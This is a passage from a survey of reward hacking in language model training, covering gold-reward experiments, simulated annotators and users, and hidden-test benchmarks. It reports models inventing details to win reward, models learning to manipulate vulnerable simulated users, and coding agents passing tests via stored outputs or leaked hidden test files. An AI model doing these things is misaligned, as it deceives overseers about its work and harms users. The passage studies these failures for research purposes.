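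Researchers can also collect more comparisons before they start. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much this can help. They treat the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ such draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$ above the mean. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, and only a fraction $p$ of these are suitable answers to a given prompt, so the gain in gold reward is at most

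$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the researchers allow. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving farther from the initial policy cannot raise this limit.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons ($M$). For each reward model they found the $n$ that gave the highest gold reward. With the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment shows steeply diminishing returns but only weakly supports the exact formula. Doubling the comparisons from 150,000 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 3%.

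Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a wider range of prompts. And finding the best $n$ requires the gold reward, which a developer working from human preferences does not have.

### What language models learned to exploit

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used gold models to find out what a language model does with the errors in its reward. They trained two small language models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, against reward models from the same two families. The reference was the average of two larger reward models. After putting both rewards on a common scale, the researchers calculated the share of the gain in learned reward that the gold reward did not match:

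$$1 - \frac{\Delta\,\text{gold reward}}{\Delta\,\text{learned reward}}$$

If the learned reward rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1, this share is 50%. The researchers also asked each model ordinary factual questions and questions about 300 things that do not exist, such as invented laws and novels.

| Language model | Reward model | Gain without gold reward | Questions unanswered | Invents details |
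|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | before training | – | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | before training | – | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and language models trained on it invented such details nearly every time, though they had often done so before training. Language models trained on the Llama reward model mostly explained how to look up an answer. In the last row, the share of factual questions answered correctly fell from 35% to 2%.

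The gold reward leveled off during training but hardly fell. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a penalty that kept the language models close to their starting point. Gao and colleagues trained mostly without such a penalty, and when they added one, its effect on the gold reward was similar to that of stopping training early. The two results are compatible if the penalty halted training near the gold reward's peak. But the steady average was poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong, because the evaluation prompts rarely included unanswerable questions. Only separate tests exposed the invented details.

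### When the gold model is wrong

Unlike a game score, a gold model is a neural network that learned from examples, and it makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues print several answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The gold model gave 0.48 to the right answer, a sponge, and 0.55 to a long sentence about how potholes let in water, so the experiment treats the pothole answer as better.

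Wang and colleagues checked their gold reward against language models from other families, which agreed with it on 85% to 87% of pairs. That is reassuring for averages over many responses, but it doesn't show which judgment was right when they disagreed. Errors that the gold model shares with the reward model under test are harder to detect, because the experiment counts them as correct. Both gold models came from the same families as the reward models, so checking against other families was an important safeguard.

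Gao and colleagues note that their experiment measures the difference between a reward model and its labels, but not the more basic difference between the labels and what people intended. The Atari experiments with human labels had the same limitation.

A gold model must also be better than the models it judges. For this reason, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) switches from an 8-billion-parameter gold model for its smaller language models to GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. Developers of the strongest models may have no better model to use. An Atari score, by contrast, remains valid however well the agent plays.

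A reference used as the training reward can also be exploited, so it is more trustworthy if the policy has never trained against it. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a small language model judged the responses during training, and the trained model learned to write very long replies and repeat earlier turns word for word. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these tricks but led to new ones. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training.

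### AlpacaFarm's simulated crowd

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) aims to imitate human annotators so that researchers can develop training methods cheaply and then repeat the best ones with people. Its simulated annotators are commercial language models, including GPT-4, that choose between two responses to an instruction. The team made 13 annotators with somewhat different preferences by varying the model and the wording and examples in the prompt. During training, the team also reversed 25% of the choices at random, a higher error rate than that of the mistaken annotator in B-Pref.

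A thousand training labels from the simulated annotators cost $6, compared with $300 from crowd workers. Without the random reversals, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time. A fourth person agreed with that majority 66% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

Dubois and colleagues tested whether the simulation leads to the right conclusions by training language models with either simulated or human labels. The same kind of annotator that supplied the labels then compared each model's responses with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won. The models in the first two rows learned only from example answers, so only their evaluation differs.

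| Method | Simulated feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 example answers | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| 52,000 example answers | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| More training on preferred responses | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Expert iteration (training on best-of-$n$ responses) | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Best of 1,024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the first two rows, so their rank correlation is 0.94, where 1 means identical order. The paper's headline figure of 0.98 also includes existing models such as GPT-4, which are easier to rank because they differ greatly in quality. The agreement is good evidence that simulated labels can be used to identify the better of these methods. However, the comparison covers few methods, all starting from the same language model and tested on fairly simple instructions.

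The simulation needed disagreement among annotators to be realistic. With human labels, continued optimization eventually made the responses worse, and the same happened with the simulated crowd. It did not happen with a single GPT-4 annotator, even though that annotator agreed with people about as often as the crowd did, so high agreement on individual labels is not enough to make a simulated annotator realistic. A researcher who relied on the single annotator would have concluded that optimization could safely continue much longer, and that best-of-1,024 sampling was much better than PPO.

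However, the realistic simulated crowd's labels were poor training data. When people judged a PPO model trained on them, it won 43% of comparisons, slightly less than the 44% it would have won without that training. PPO won 50% with labels from the single GPT-4 annotator and 55% with human labels. The simulation is better for choosing a method than for training a model that people will use. The simulated annotators also had some biases that differed from people's. They favored whichever response came first and responses from their own underlying model. Dubois and colleagues randomized the order to counter the first bias.

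### Simulated users

A language model can also simulate an assistant's user. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an assistant trained with a simulated user earned more and more reward while its real ability at the tasks declined, because it had adapted to that user's quirks. Making the simulated user's replies more varied reduced the problem.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. The experimenters could detect this because they had decided which users were vulnerable. They wouldn't know this about real users, and average satisfaction would barely change if 2% of conversations went wrong.

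### Hidden tests as a withheld reward

Programming tasks offer a reference that does not depend on a model's judgment, because a computer can run the program and compare its output with the correct one. An experimenter can show an agent some of the tests and withhold the rest. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, did this with 30 large tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. The agent also receives a written specification that requires the combinations to work. The researchers measure reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates:

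$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

The agents, including Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Opus 4.6, passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The worst gaps grew with the size of the task, by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

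| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| C compiler, earlier attempt | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 points |

The first program was a 2,900-line table of outputs that Codex had collected by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. Codex had already written a real compiler in the same run, but the search procedure chose the table because it passed more visible tests. The database is more typical. Each of its commands worked alone but failed in combination with others, and nothing suggests that the agent meant to cheat.

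Calling every such gap reward hacking is therefore misleading. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a program can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones without any exploit. The paper counts only solutions that copy values from the visible tests or return fixed answers as reward hacking. The gap reliably measures how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality, but finding the cause of the gap requires reading the code.

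This distinction helps explain why Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps with more capable models, while *ImpossibleBench* (2025) reports that stronger models generally cheat more. The tasks in *ImpossibleBench* have no honest solution, so a model can pass the tests only by cheating. In *SpecBench*, a weaker model can produce a large gap simply by failing to build a working program.

Hidden tests can miss cheating too. *EvilGenie* (2025) describes three cases in which Claude Code with Sonnet 4 used a shortcut that passed both the visible and hidden tests, because neither included an input that would have exposed it. Hidden tests can also leak. Cursor, which makes programming software, reports that one agent obtained the hidden test files and wrote the expected error message directly into its program. Covering part of the screen was enough to hide the score on Atari, but a programming agent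 may be able to search the internet for hidden tests.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds known loopholes into tasks so that a program can record with certainty whether an agent uses them. This certainty does not extend to loopholes that the designers overlooked.

Showing the agent more tests does not reliably close the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added combined features to the visible tests, the average gap for the database fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. Hidden tests also cover less than an Atari score does. The score is defined for every situation an agent can reach, while *SpecBench* has about 93 hidden tests per task, and a program can pass them all and still fail on other inputs. Even a complete set of tests would check only what the program does, but the owner of a database may also want code that another programmer can understand.
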